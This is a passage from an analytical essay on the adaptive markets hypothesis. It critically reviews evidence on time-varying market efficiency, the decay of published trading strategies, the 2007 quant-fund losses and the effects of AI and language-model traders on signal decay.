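Zou and colleagues ran each setting 128 times. In one experiment, they released a burst of very good or very bad news between noon and 1:30 pm, shifted the share's underlying value in the same direction and made trading harder. Good news increased diversity, as a language-model trader that had dominated the market became less dominant and several other types grew. Bad news reduced diversity, and language-model traders ended up with more of the market. In both cases, random shocks caused most of the immediate disruption, and selection then shaped the new mix of traders.

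They also removed each term in turn and measured concentration by summing the squared shares. One divided by this sum is the number of equally large types that would give the same concentration. The full model had the equivalent of about five types. Without selection there were about twelve, without innovation about two, and without random shocks about four. The first two results follow largely from the equation, since selection favours the leading types and innovation moves the shares back towards the target mix.

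FinEvo is weak evidence of how quickly a real market would adapt, because Zou and colleagues choose how strongly selection acts and apply it every five minutes. In the three-strategy market, wealth moves only as fast as traders make and lose money.

One of their tables also has strange results. In simulations of a single day in July 2025, a language-model trader called ReAct lost 68.5% on average but had a Sharpe ratio of about 16. DQN, which learns by trial and error, lost 88.5% but had a ratio of about 13.4. Two neural-network traders gained more than 400%.

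An investor can lose money overall even when the average return is positive, so a negative total return can occur with a positive Sharpe ratio. Zou and colleagues calculate the ratio from returns over short intervals and scale it up to a year. But ReAct's two figures could both be right for one session only if its five-minute returns had a standard deviation of around 30%. Even a ratio of 16, measured over one day, is only about one standard deviation above zero (16 × √(1/252)). The ratios are therefore a poor guide to which traders did well.

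### Ecologies of real traders

In real markets, the main difficulty is knowing who is trading. Scholl and colleagues compare it to watching one animal eat another without being able to see what kind either is. Regulators may be able to obtain every participant's accounts, but most researchers cannot.

Finland is an exception, because its central register records the shareholdings of individual Finnish investors. *Identification of clusters of investors from their real trading activity* (2011) uses this register to study trading in Nokia shares on 1,300 days between 1998 and 2003. The method links two investors if their decisions to buy or sell coincide on more days than chance would explain, then looks for clusters of linked investors. Foreign investors can hold shares through an intermediary, so the register doesn't always identify them.

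*Patterns of trading profiles at the Nordic Stock Exchange* (2015) extends the method to other companies. Using one year of trading in each company, it links 576 investors in Nokia but only 67 in the paper company Stora Enso. The linked investors include households, companies, financial firms, public bodies and non-profit organisations. Investors may share a strategy without trading on the same days, so the clusters probably miss some of the strategies in use.

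In *Long-term ecology of investors in a financial market*, Musciotto, Marotta and colleagues (2018) followed clusters of investors over a longer period. In some clusters, certain categories of investor remained more common than chance would explain. Groups of investors also adopted, used and later abandoned strategies over many different lengths of time. Musciotto and colleagues consider this compatible with the adaptive markets hypothesis. The findings are direct evidence that the mix of strategies changes, but they don't show that the changes make prices more or less efficient.

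The study covered Nokia trading from 1995 to 2009, including the rise and collapse of technology shares and the 2008 financial crisis. Wealth Professional's *More investment strategies mean more volatile prices* reports that prices fluctuated more when investors used more strategies. The researchers could not tell whether a wider range of strategies made prices less stable or turbulent prices led investors to try new strategies.

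To estimate a community matrix for real traders, researchers would have to measure how each cluster's returns changed as the wealth of the other clusters rose and fell. Even complete records of who traded would leave many entries uncertain, because fifteen years of returns can confirm a Sharpe ratio advantage of about 0.5 but not one of 0.1.

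## Does measured market efficiency rise and fall over time?

Lo's 2004 paper supported the adaptive markets hypothesis with a chart of monthly US share returns from 1871 to 2003. For each month, Lo calculated the autocorrelation of returns over the preceding five years. If prices follow a random walk, this autocorrelation is zero, so he treated distance from zero as a sign of inefficiency. The autocorrelation rose and fell in what looked like cycles, and Lo concluded that the market had been more efficient in parts of the 1950s than in the early 1990s. That would count against the view that markets become steadily more efficient as data and computers improve.

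### How much of the chart is chance?

Five years contain only 60 monthly returns. An autocorrelation estimated from n independent returns has a standard error of about 1/√n, or 0.13 here. So even if the true autocorrelation is always zero, the estimates will vary, with about 95% of them falling between −0.25 and +0.25. Estimates from two separate five-year periods have to differ by about 0.36 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

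The apparent cycles are weak evidence too, because neighbouring windows share almost all their data, as they do in Lo's later comparison of risk and return. A series of coin tosses measured over such windows would also show long, smooth swings.

A fairer test would use only the 26 windows that don't overlap. If the true autocorrelation never changed, the 26 estimates would have a standard deviation of about 0.13, and a standard deviation above about 0.16 would be evidence at the 5% level that it did change. Even this test would detect change too often, because a few very large monthly swings, such as those of the early 1930s, can dominate a window and make its estimate less reliable.

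Another problem is that Lo used a long series, compiled by the economist Robert Shiller, in which the monthly prices for most of the period are averages of daily closing prices. Suppose a share trades at $100 until the middle of February, then jumps to $102 and stays there. Its average price is $100 in January, $101 in February and $102 in March. The averages rise by about 1% twice in a row, although the price moved only once.

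Holbrook Working worked out the size of this effect in 1960. If a price follows a random walk and each month's figure is an average over m days, the autocorrelation of the monthly changes is

(m² − 1) / (2(2m² + 1))

With 21 trading days in a month, this is about 0.249, so a perfectly efficient market would appear in the chart at about 0.25, with chance moving the estimates between roughly 0.02 and 0.48. An estimate near zero for a five-year period would be a sign that returns tended to reverse, even though it looks most efficient in the chart. The chart cannot show whether the 1950s were more efficient than the 1990s.

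### Currency trading rules

A stronger test is to apply trading rules that worked in the past to later data. Christopher Neely, Paul Weller and Joshua Ulrich did this for currencies in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis: Evidence from the Foreign Exchange Market* (2009). They drew three predictions from Lo's hypothesis: opportunities for profit generally exist, learning and competition gradually erode them, and complex strategies stay profitable longer than simple ones.

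Trading rules need to be tested on later data because it is easy to find one that worked by luck. A *moving-average rule* buys a currency when its average price over a short recent period is above its average over a longer one. Neely and colleagues point out that averages of one to 200 days can be paired in 19,900 ways. If none of these rules had any value, about a thousand would still pass a test at the 5% level.

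They therefore collected rules from earlier studies and tested them on the years after each study's data ended. *Filter rules* buy a currency once it has risen by a set percentage from a recent low, and sell once it has fallen by the same percentage from a recent high. *Channel rules* buy when the price rises above its highest level over a set number of previous days. The other rules came from statistical forecasting models or from a computer program that evolved them on early data. The table shows average annual returns after trading costs.

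| Rules | Original period | Return | Later period | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter rules | 1973–80 | 5.11% | 1981–2005 | 2.92% |
| Filter and moving-average rules | 1976–90 | almost 7% | 1991–2005 | −0.11% |
| Channel rules | 1982–90 | 5.74% | 1991–2005 | 1.91% |
| Forecasts from past returns (ARIMA model) | 1979–87 | 7.09% | 1987–2005 | 2.97% |
| Rules evolved by computer | 1981–95 | 2.94% | 1995–2005 | 0.15% |
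| Forecasts that allow for regime changes (Markov model) | early 1980s–1998 | 6.24% | 1999–2005 | 2.87% |

Average returns fell for every group. Trading costs don't explain the decline, because Neely and colleagues charged 0.10% for switching from buying to selling in 1973 and reduced that to about 0.02% by 2005. Charging the average cost throughout would have understated recent returns. The capital asset pricing model doesn't explain the profits, because the rules' returns were almost unrelated to the stock market's.

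If the early profits were luck, returns should have dropped abruptly as soon as each original study's data ended. A gradual decline would be more likely if other traders were learning the rules. Neely and colleagues found little sign of an abrupt drop except in the second group, and concluded that the profits of the 1970s and 1980s were genuine. Returns to the first group of filter rules fell by an average of about 0.21 percentage points a year.

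The estimates are imprecise, however. For the first group, the average Sharpe ratio fell from 0.84 to 0.41. With under eight years of data before the change and about 25 after it, the standard error of such a fall for a single currency is about 0.4, nearly as large as the fall itself. The fall was statistically significant for only one of the ten currencies, the British pound. Returns declined for nine of them, which is more persuasive, but the ten are far from independent tests because all were priced in dollars and the euro replaced several of them in 1999. With data this noisy, a test could also easily miss an abrupt drop.

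The evidence gave only moderate support to the prediction about complexity. Profits from the second group of simple rules had disappeared by the early 1990s, while channel rules and statistical models still made some money. But the evolved rules, which could be far more complicated than a filter, earned almost nothing after 1995. Filters of 4% or more, which are about as simple as a trading rule can be, earned roughly as much after 1980 as before.

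Neely and colleagues consider the results consistent with the adaptive markets hypothesis and inconsistent with the efficient market hypothesis. A defender of efficient markets could reply that floating exchange rates were new in 1973 and traders needed time to learn their behavior. Both explanations are consistent with a decline. Lo also expects opportunities to return when competition eases, but this study contains no clear case of a rule that stopped working and later recovered.

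### Crashes, crises and bubbles

Kim, Shamsuddin and Lim (2011), in *Stock return predictability and the adaptive markets hypothesis*, studied the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large US companies, from 1900 to 2009. They found that the predictability of returns varied over time and was related to market conditions. Returns were highly predictable during economic and political crises. They were less predictable during economic bubbles than in normal times.

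The estimates for market crashes showed no statistically significant predictability, but they were too uncertain to show that prices were efficient. Crashes are short and their returns are volatile, so a test may have little chance of detecting a pattern even if there is one.

The labels also depend partly on hindsight. People often call a rise in prices a bubble only after prices have collapsed, and a crash is by definition a run of large falls. If researchers sort periods by what prices did and then measure how prices behaved, they may find a connection that no trader could have used at the time. Wars and political crises are better categories because people can identify them without looking at share prices.

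According to LeCompte in *Variation in Long-run Stock Market Predictability*, a January 2010 draft of the study also found a long-term trend, with some predictability before 1980 and little afterwards. The draft listed possible reasons, including better trading technology, new regulations, changes in brokers' practices, and a more stable economy and political system. New technology could have brought in better competitors, and stability would have given existing traders time to adapt. Lo's hypothesis allows for both explanations, and we cannot distinguish between them using the Dow's returns alone.

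In 2016 Andrew Urquhart and Frank McGroarty tested whether daily returns were predictable for share indexes in the United States, Britain, Japan and the euro area from 1990 to 2014. Using moving windows, they found periods with significant predictability and periods without it in each market. Some market conditions were related to predictability, but the relationship differed from one market to another. These differences are consistent with Lo's hypothesis, because each market has its own traders, but they would also be expected if many of the relationships were due to chance.

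Noguer i Alonso (2025), in *Financial Information Theory*, measured predictability differently. *Mutual information* is the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a fund that tracks the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, he estimated the mutual information between each day's return and the previous day's, using moving windows of 252 trading days between 2000 and 2025. He then divided it by a measure of the returns' own uncertainty, their entropy H:

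normalised mutual information = I(yesterday; today) / √(H(yesterday) × H(today))

The result is zero if the two returns are independent. It was below 0.05 for 77.9% of the time, reached 0.20 to 0.25 during the 2008–09 financial crisis, and rose sharply again in the 2020 pandemic. Noguer i Alonso interprets this to mean that the market is usually efficient and becomes less so in a crisis.

A simpler explanation is that mutual information picks up every kind of dependence, including the tendency of large price swings to follow other large swings, which Fama's definition of efficiency allows. A measure based on mutual information may well rise in every crisis even if nobody can forecast the direction of prices.

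Dividing by entropy can exaggerate the effect. If returns are written as fractions (a 1% gain is 0.01), their entropy is negative. For normally distributed returns, it is about −3.2 when the daily standard deviation is 1%, and about −2.1 in a turbulent period when it is 3%. Dividing the same mutual information by these entropies gives a result about 50% higher in the turbulent period.

The measure also reached 0.15 to 0.20 in 2004–05, when there was no crisis. Elsewhere, the paper includes those years in a calm period when the measure was typically below 0.05. Noguer i Alonso warns that apparent inefficiency may be sampling variation, and that a formal test would compare the results with reshuffled data. The 0.05 threshold is not based on such a test, so we cannot tell from the 77.9% figure how often the market was efficient.

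### Efficiency as a network

These studies test markets one at a time. Bhandari, Sahu and Parida (2026), in *The Network Adaptive Market Hypothesis*, try to make Lo's idea more precise by letting the efficiency of each market depend on the others. They start with the *Hurst exponent*, H, which is 0.5 for a random walk, higher if price movements tend to continue and lower if they tend to reverse. The efficiency E of market i is then

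E(i) = φ(H(i)) + sum over other markets j of A(i, j) × E(j) + g(Q)

φ(H) = 1 − 2|H − 0.5|

A(i, j) is the strength of the information flow from market j to market i, and Q measures how clearly the network divides into groups. For example, two markets that each have a Hurst exponent of 0.55 have a local efficiency of 0.9. If the flow is 0.1 in each direction and Q contributes nothing, the equation for each market becomes E = 0.9 + 0.1E, so both have an efficiency of 1.

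Bhandari and colleagues applied this to 17 national share indexes and five commodities between 2001 and 2026, in 25 windows of about two years each. The theory led them to expect the network to amplify shocks more strongly in a crisis. A standard measure of amplification averaged 0.106 in crisis windows and 0.108 in calm ones, so the data didn't support this expectation.

It is less clear that E measures efficiency. The flow from one market to another is based on how much the first market's past returns help to predict the second's next return. Fama would count such predictability as possible evidence against efficiency, but the equation adds it to a market's efficiency score. Japan, for example, has the highest average E, even though its average Hurst exponent is the furthest from 0.5 of the 22 markets and Bhandari and colleagues place it alone in their least efficient group. Part of the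 reason may be that Tokyo closes before New York opens, so American news from one day affects Japanese prices the next.

The links are uncertain. There are 462 possible links between the 22 markets, and when Bhandari and colleagues applied a strict correction for testing so many, none remained significant in any window. They attribute this largely to their simulations, which could produce only a limited range of significance levels. An uncorrected test at the 5% level would keep about 23 links by chance, and theirs kept between 18 and 51. They based their main results on the strongest 30% of the positive links instead.

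The Hurst exponents have similar problems. Over the whole period, none of the 22 differs significantly from 0.5. In individual windows they range from 0.24 for the United States in 2013–15 to 0.74 for Italy in 2009–10, but each window has only 252 returns, so chance could account for much of this spread. Two other methods of estimating the exponent also rank the markets very differently from the main method, with rank correlations of 0.09 and −0.31.

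The figures also give reason to doubt that markets become less efficient in crises. The exponent was higher in crisis windows than in calm ones for 16 of the 17 share indexes. For the United States, the reported averages imply an exponent of about 0.43 in calm windows and 0.52 in crises. By this measure, American share prices were closer to a random walk in the crises. Those crises include 2008–09, when Noguer i Alonso's measure showed American shares at their least efficient.

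### Could any result refute the hypothesis?

If the adaptive markets hypothesis would fit either a rise or a fall in market efficiency during a crisis, it is fair to ask what evidence would count against it. Laurence Siegel of the CFA Institute Research Foundation raised this objection in his Advisor Perspectives review of Lo's 2017 book. He applied the philosopher Karl Popper's standard that some possible observation must be able to refute a hypothesis. Siegel argued that Lo had collected perceptive observations about people and markets but had not produced a theory, which would specify what should happen under given conditions and by what mechanism.

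Siegel found only one prediction, Lo's claim that some assets, such as Treasury securities, have more efficient prices than others, such as works of art. He thought this was more realistic than the efficient market hypothesis but not directly testable in the same way. In his view, a single abnormal profit that competition fails to remove would refute the efficient market hypothesis. This understates how hard that hypothesis is to test, because of the joint hypothesis problem.

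Lo had conceded part of the point. He wrote that the hypothesis needed much more research to become "operationally meaningful", Samuelson's term for statements that evidence could refute, at least under ideal conditions.

One reply is that formal models based on the hypothesis do make predictions. Brennan and Lo's model predicts that probability matching will evolve when everyone faces the same risk and disappear when the risks are independent. An experiment on fast-breeding organisms could prove this prediction wrong, but it would provide little evidence about markets because the model has no prices.

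Models with prices or competing traders, such as the Santa Fe market and the minority game, differ on whether more adaptation makes a market more efficient, so someone could find an adaptive model to fit whatever happened in a real market. Siegel's objection is therefore right about the general hypothesis, though not about individual models.

More measurement does not necessarily help. In *Geopolitical and Institutional Constraints on Adaptive Market Efficiency*, Garrone (2026) proposes a score for where adaptive efficiency is likely to hold. The score is a core group of companies' share of total market value, after each company's value is multiplied by ratings for its geopolitical position and the quality of the institutions around it. With illustrative ratings, the score is 0.77. But the core group consists of the largest companies, which hold about 74% of the market value before weighting,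 so the score mostly reflects how Garrone chose the group. He also says the score is not meant to predict returns, so returns cannot prove it wrong.

It is more useful to split the hypothesis into three claims, since different results would count against each.

The most modest claim is that price efficiency varies over time. The currency study and the century of Dow returns both support it, although changes in the return investors require could explain some of the variation. The claim would be doubtful if, in many markets, estimates from non-overlapping windows differed by no more than sampling error. Lo's chart could not rule this out for US shares.

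A stronger claim is that efficiency varies with market conditions. Kim and colleagues' results support this, but findings on crises conflict, and Urquhart and McGroarty found that the relationship differed between countries. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to say in advance which conditions should raise predictability, then look at markets and years they had not yet examined. If those conditions made no difference, that would count against the claim.

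The most distinctive claim of Lo's hypothesis is that efficiency varies because the mix of traders and strategies changes. None of these studies tests this directly, because they all measure prices or returns but not the money behind each strategy. Musciotto and colleagues did follow groups of investors in Finland, but they did not show that changes in the groups made prices more or less efficient.

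Lo's account could be tested against what happened after Long-Term Capital Management collapsed. It implies that trading on price gaps between similar bonds became more profitable while few funds were left, and less profitable as funds returned. If records of the funds' capital showed no such relationship, that would be evidence against his account. The account also implies that currency trading rules lost their profits fastest where the most money followed them. Neely and colleagues cite a 1992 survey in which 90% of major London dealers said they used charts for forecasts of a week or less, but the survey did not record how much money followed each rule.

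## What happens to a profitable strategy once others adopt it?

Investors rarely reveal when they start using a new strategy, but researchers publish the patterns they find in share returns. The publication dates show roughly when other investors could have learned about each pattern. McLean and Pontiff used these dates in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (2016) to study 97 characteristics that earlier papers had used to predict which shares would do well, such as a low share price relative to the company's assets. For each, they formed a *long-short portfolio*, which buys the shares that rank best and sells short those that rank worst.

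Compared with the years the original researchers had studied, average returns were 26% lower between the end of their data and publication, and 58% lower after publication. A portfolio that earned 1% a month in the original study would therefore then have earned 0.74% a month until publication and 0.42% afterwards.

The fall before publication mainly reflects luck. Researchers are more likely to publish a pattern that looks strong in their data, and part of that strength is chance, which doesn't carry over into later years. A few investors may already have found the pattern themselves or read an early draft, so McLean and Pontiff treat the 26% as an upper limit on the effect of luck. Luck in the original data cannot explain the further fall of 32 percentage points after publication, which McLean and Pontiff attribute to investors who traded on the research.

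Another of their findings supports this. After publication, each portfolio's returns moved more closely with those of portfolios based on other published characteristics, as one would expect if the same investors had begun trading them all. But trading was also cheaper and faster in the years after publication. The papers appeared at different times, so no single change in the market can explain all the declines, but a gradual fall in trading costs could explain some of them.

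Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, examined about 200 published long-short portfolios using more recent data. The table shows the median monthly return in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). "Large companies" are those that are both among the 3,000 most valuable and in the group that makes up 90% of the market's total value.

| Period | All shares | Large companies |
|---|---|---|
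| Through 2005 | 48 | 26 |
| From 2006 | 19 | 7 |

The fall from 48 to 7 comes from comparing all shares in the early period with only large companies in the later one. When the same group is compared across both periods, the median fell by about 60% for all shares and 73% for large companies. Chen and Welch also split the data at the end of 2005 rather than at each paper's publication, so their results combine the effect of publication with that of electronic trading and decimal prices.

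Even the last 7 basis points may be luck. A portfolio's t-statistic is its average return divided by the standard error of that average. If every portfolio's true return were zero, chance alone would give the t-statistics a variance of about 1. For large companies after 2005, Chen and Welch found a variance of 1.09, so chance could account for about 92% of that variance. After they corrected for chance, their estimate of the best portfolio's return fell from 66 basis points a month to 6.

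Returns held up better among the smallest companies, but their shares are the most expensive to trade. Chen and Welch cite an estimate that the average portfolio, with all shares included, lost about one basis point a month after costs from 2006 on. As in Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the remaining patterns cost too much to exploit.

### Decline without imitators

A decline in a strategy's returns does not prove that others have adopted it, because chance or changes in risk, volatility, trading costs or the companies in the sample can produce similar declines. In *Return-Decay Residuals and Tail-Risk Forecasting*, Lee (2025) originally interpreted performance below a fitted curve of decline as a sign of crowding, but a September 2026 revision abandons that interpretation.

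In Lee's simplified model, as in Farmer's, N competing traders leave 1/(N + 1) of the original opportunity. If that opportunity is 1% and there are four traders, 0.2% remains. This would fall to 0.1% if five more traders joined, or if the original opportunity shrank to 0.5% with no new traders. Someone who sees only the returns cannot tell whether competition increased or the original opportunity shrank.

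Lee also shows how easily a measure of past performance can seem to predict crashes. Suppose a strategy's monthly returns are random, and call the worst 10% of months crashes. Crashes are 1.61 times as common in months when the average return over the latest 36 months is negative as in other months, but only because the average includes the crash itself. Crashes in the following month are equally common whether or not the average is negative.

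Evidence from strategies that banks sell to large investors also points away from crowding. In *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests*, Liu (2026) studied 1,726 of these strategies, each marketed with a *backtest* showing how its rules would have performed on past data. Liu scaled every strategy to 10% volatility and found that annual returns were 2.1 to 3.1 percentage points lower just after launch than just before.

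Most of the good performance before launch was common to all strategies of the same type. For example, if a bank launched a momentum strategy after an unusually good period for momentum, its backtest looked excellent, and then returns fell back towards normal. Strategies launched in the most favourable fifth of conditions declined by over four percentage points more than those launched in the least favourable fifth. Liu measured crowding indirectly, by the number of similar strategies launched around the same time, and this number did not predict the average decline. More crowding did make the backtest a less reliable guide to live returns over the first six months, but not over the first twelve months.

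Liu also cites a 2022 study in which Falck and colleagues attributed most of the decline after publication to *overfitting*, which means fitting rules to chance features of past data. This conflicts with McLean and Pontiff's estimate that informed trading had the larger effect. To settle the disagreement, researchers would need to know who was trading on each pattern and when.

### The quantitative funds in August 2007

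The losses of quantitative hedge funds in August 2007 are better evidence that many investors had adopted similar strategies. These funds use statistical models to choose shares. A typical one bought hundreds that its models favoured and sold short an equal value of others, so a general rise or fall in share prices should have had little effect on it.

The funds kept their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy of this type. Each day, it buys the shares that did worst the day before and sells short those that did best:

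weight of share i = −(1/N) × (yesterday's return on i − yesterday's average return)

where N is the number of shares. If the average share rose 1% yesterday and one share fell 2%, the strategy buys that share in proportion to the three-point gap. It makes money when prices bounce back, as they often do after somebody's large order has pushed them too far.

This strategy earned an average of 1.38% a day in 1995, before trading costs. Nobody could have earned that much in practice, because it required trading almost 4,800 different shares every day. The average fell to 0.57% by 1998 and to 0.13% in the first eight months of 2007. Meanwhile, the hedge funds most likely to use such strategies grew to manage over $160 billion. Khandani and Lo attribute the decline partly to this competition and partly to calmer markets, better technology and the change to decimal prices.

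A fund could make up for smaller profits by borrowing more. In 1998, a fund with $100 of its own might have bought $100 of shares and sold short another $100, for a leverage ratio of 2:1. To earn the same return from the simulated strategy in 2006, it would have needed a ratio of almost 8:1, with about $400 on each side. The table shows the simulated returns for four days in August 2007, at the usual 2:1 and at 8:1.

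| Date | Return at 2:1 | Return at 8:1 |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 August | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 August | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 August | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday 10 August | +5.92% | +23.67% |

A fund that started with 8:1 leverage and left its positions unchanged would have lost about 27% of its capital by Thursday evening, but its total loss would have been less than 4% by Friday evening. On Thursday evening its positions would have been worth about 11 times its remaining capital, and it would have needed lenders willing to let it keep them. A fund that closed its positions that evening would have missed Friday's rebound.

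Real funds also suffered large losses. One of Highbridge Capital Management's funds was down 18% for the month by 8 August, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Khandani and Lo's follow-up paper, also titled *What Happened To The Quants In August 2007?* (2008). A Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

Khandani and Lo propose that a large fund or bank suddenly closed a portfolio of this type, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on American mortgages. It had to sell the shares it owned and buy back those it had sold short. This lowered the prices of shares that similar funds owned and raised the prices of shares they had bet against. Those funds lost money and cut their own positions, which pushed prices further. The S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday, so a general fall in the market cannot explain the losses on those days. The rebound on Friday suggests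 that the selling had ended and that the underlying value of the shares had not changed.

The funds probably held similar portfolios because they searched the same historical data with similar methods, found the same well-known patterns, and often relied on risk software from the same few suppliers. Spreading money over hundreds of shares did little to protect a fund when its competitors held many of the same ones.

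In their 2008 paper, Khandani and Lo tested this explanation with data on trading volume. They ranked companies by five characteristics that quantitative funds commonly used. Three compared the share price with the company's assets, profits or cash flow, and two measured recent growth in its share price or profits. If funds were closing portfolios based on these rankings, shares in companies near the top and bottom should have traded more heavily than those in the middle, and they did. The rankings explained over 10% of the differences in trading volume between companies in early August, but always less than 5% before July.

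This is more informative than a decline in returns because it helps identify what investors were buying and selling. It doesn't identify the investors, and Khandani and Lo call their account tentative. They also found signs that market makers began withdrawing money on 8 August, which would have made each sale move prices further.

The same simulated strategy had shown no sign of trouble in August 1998, when Long-Term Capital Management was collapsing. Khandani and Lo suggest that fewer firms traded both bonds and shares in this way at the time, and that the share funds had less money and borrowed less. By 2007, losses on mortgages could spread to funds that owned no mortgages. Crowding had reduced the strategy's everyday profits and added a risk that an earlier backtest could not have shown.

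### When retraining can help

Funds that build on the same AI model could also come to resemble each other. Zhang (2025), in *Trading with the Devil*, studied *foundation models*, which a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to their own tasks. Zhang adapted five such models to forecast share and cryptocurrency prices one second ahead, and created many strategies from each by varying settings such as when to cut a loss. Strategies built on these models were more alike in risk and return than strategies built on conventional neural networks. This suggests that they used similar signals, although two strategies can have the same average return and volatility without making the same trades.

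Zhang also tested whether regular retraining would preserve a model's profits by retuning the first version of Google's TimesFM every week on the latest 12 months of data. The model's simulated Sharpe ratio still fell steadily from early 2023 to early 2025, as did Zhang's estimate of the best ratio anyone could achieve with it.

Zhang concludes that the market gradually absorbed the model's signals as more people adopted such models and competitors found better ways to use them, but the study doesn't measure adoption. The decline began months before Google published TimesFM in October 2023, so traders using TimesFM cannot have caused the early decline. The publication of the first and second versions brought no abrupt change either. Competitors using other models may have found the same patterns, or the patterns may have weakened for unrelated reasons.

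Retraining can restore a model's profits when a market pattern reverses, but it can't fix every cause of lost profits. Suppose a share that falls 1% today tends to rise 0.1% tomorrow, and a model has learned to buy after such falls. If conditions change so that a 1% fall tends to be followed by another fall of 0.1% the next day, the old model loses money. A retrained model learns the new pattern, sells instead of buying, and earns as much as before.

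Now suppose the original pattern stays the same, but other traders learn it too. They buy after each fall until the expected rise is only 0.01%. A retrained model forecasts this smaller rise as accurately as possible. But if its owner bets in proportion to the forecast, the Sharpe ratio is only about a tenth of what it was, and it would have been the same without retraining. Retraining can't recover the profit that competitors have taken, but the owner can use the new forecast to bet less, or to stop if the remaining profit doesn't cover trading costs.

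We can tell the two cases apart by running a retrained model alongside an untouched copy. The retrained model should do much better if conditions have changed, but both should do badly if competitors have used up the pattern. Zhang's test of decay over time includes only the retrained model, so we cannot tell how much the weekly updates helped. Both may also happen at once, since a year's data might contain new patterns as well as old ones that are no longer profitable.

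*AI-Driven Alpha Decay* (Meng and Chen, 2026) suggests that managers blame "market regime change" for a decline that their own combined trading has caused. The mistake is easy to make because they can't observe what returns would have been if AI systems hadn't traded on the pattern. A manager who makes it may keep paying for more data and more frequent retraining when it would be better to give the strategy up.

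### Trading on headlines with a language model

Language models provide another case of declining returns, although nobody retrained the model. In *Can ChatGPT Forecast Stock Price Movements?*, Lopez-Lira and Tang (2023) asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, whether news headlines were good, bad or neutral for a company's share price. The October 2025 version covers headlines about 4,123 US companies from October 2021 to May 2024. GPT-4's training data ended in September 2021, so it could not have memorised how share prices moved after these headlines.

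GPT-4 usually predicted which way prices would move at the open after overnight news. An investor who traded at the opening price was too late to profit from that first move, but prices then tended to drift further in the same direction. A strategy of buying after good news, selling short after bad news, and closing all positions at the end of the day earned an average of 0.34% a day before trading costs. Lopez-Lira and Tang say that only traders with very low costs, such as market makers, could have exploited this.

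The drift was strongest for small companies and after bad news, and it varied with the type of news. Prices responded quickly to earnings reports and clinical trial results, and drifted little afterward. Reports of company insiders buying or selling shares are harder to interpret, and prices responded to them more slowly.

The strategy's annualised Sharpe ratio fell from 6.54 in the last quarter of 2021 to 3.68 in 2022, 2.33 in 2023 and 1.22 in the first five months of 2024. Lopez-Lira and Tang see the decline as suggestive evidence that investors had started using language models to read the news, which would make prices respond faster. They acknowledge that changing market conditions could also have contributed.

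The dates do not fit this explanation well. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, so almost all of the fall from 6.54 to 3.68 happened before the public could use it. Some investment firms adopted earlier language models during 2022, but probably far fewer than later used ChatGPT.

The figures are also uncertain. The standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of years, or about 2 for a quarter, 1.5 for five months and 1 for a year. The fall from 3.68 in 2022 to 1.22 in 2024 is about 1.3 times its standard error. The fall from the first period to the last is about twice its standard error, so a real decline is likely, but its timing is unclear.

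Comparing how well GPT-4 predicted the first price move each year could help to identify the cause better than the Sharpe ratios do. If investors were simply reacting faster, the model should have predicted that move as well in 2024 as in 2021, while the later drift shrank. If the news or the market had changed in ways the model did not capture, its predictions of the first move should have become worse too.

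Language models may still find information that prices do not fully reflect. Lehner and Lopez-Lira (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Time Capsule*, used models whose knowledge stops at a fixed date. The information these models extracted from older public text was associated with companies' later performance and share returns, even after controlling for standard valuation measures. This association doesn't guarantee a profit after costs, but it suggests that traders had not fully used the public information.

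Newer systems make trading decisions themselves instead of just classifying headlines. In *Agentic Trading*, Xia, You and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on language-model traders up to September 2026. In 80 of the studies, the system chose trades and the researchers measured the results in a backtest, a simulation or live trading. Only 47 of the 80 reported trading costs, and 50 reported splitting the data by date so that the system could not learn from future data. Without these precautions, a system may look profitable even if it has no edge for competitors to erode.

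A short live test may cover only a rising market, in which an AI trader with a high beta will do well without any skill in choosing shares. A test needs to include falling markets too, and it needs to run for more than six months, which is too short to tell whether a good Sharpe ratio came from skill or luck.

### The half-life of a trading signal

Meng and Chen propose a formula for how quickly AI adoption wears away a strategy's profits. The half-life is the time it takes for a newly discovered pattern to lose half of its excess return:

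half-life = ln 2 / (θ + δ), with δ = Nφρa/λ

Here θ is the rate at which the pattern would fade without AI traders, and δ is the extra decay they cause. N is the number of investment institutions, φ is the share that use AI, ρ is how similar their signals are, a is how aggressively they trade, and λ is how much their orders move the price.

Meng and Chen set θ, the rate of decay without AI traders, at 0.012 a month, which gives a half-life of about 58 months. If 70% of institutions use AI and the similarity of their signals is 0.6, the model gives a half-life of 18 months. That half-life requires a total decay rate, θ + δ, of about 0.0385 a month, so AI traders must add roughly 0.0265, more than twice θ.

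Most of the effect comes from the early adopters. If δ grows in proportion to adoption, the half-life falls from 58 months with no AI users to about 27 at 35% adoption, and then only to 18 at 70%. Meng and Chen nevertheless say that each new adopter shortens the half-life at an increasing rate.

Meng and Chen base θ on how quickly McLean and Pontiff found that returns faded after publication. But if informed trading caused much of that fading, θ already includes the effect of competition. The formula also divides by λ, so a pattern lasts longer when orders move the price more. That contradicts the paper's explanation that patterns decay faster in thin markets because each order moves the price more.

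The 18-month figure is what Meng and Chen's model implies under certain assumptions, not a measurement. Their section on empirical evidence does not test it on real trading signals. They report that the portfolios of large investors became 42% more similar between 2013 and 2024, but they simulated those portfolios, calibrating them to patterns in official filings, and they also simulated the hedge-fund returns.

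### Has any strategy recovered?

The bond trading that ruined Long-Term Capital Management is Lo's best example of a strategy that recovered after competitors left. The quantitative share strategy also provides some evidence of recovery. Khandani and Lo report that its simulated Sharpe ratio fell from 53.87 in 1995 to 3.46 in 2001, rose to 11.07 in 2004, and dropped to 2.79 in 2007.

The apparent recovery came mainly from less volatile returns. Between 2001 and 2004 the average daily return rose only from 0.31% to 0.37%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the standard deviation fell from 1.43% to 0.53%. An investor who could borrow cheaply would have welcomed the change, but it is not clear evidence that competitors had left and profits had returned.

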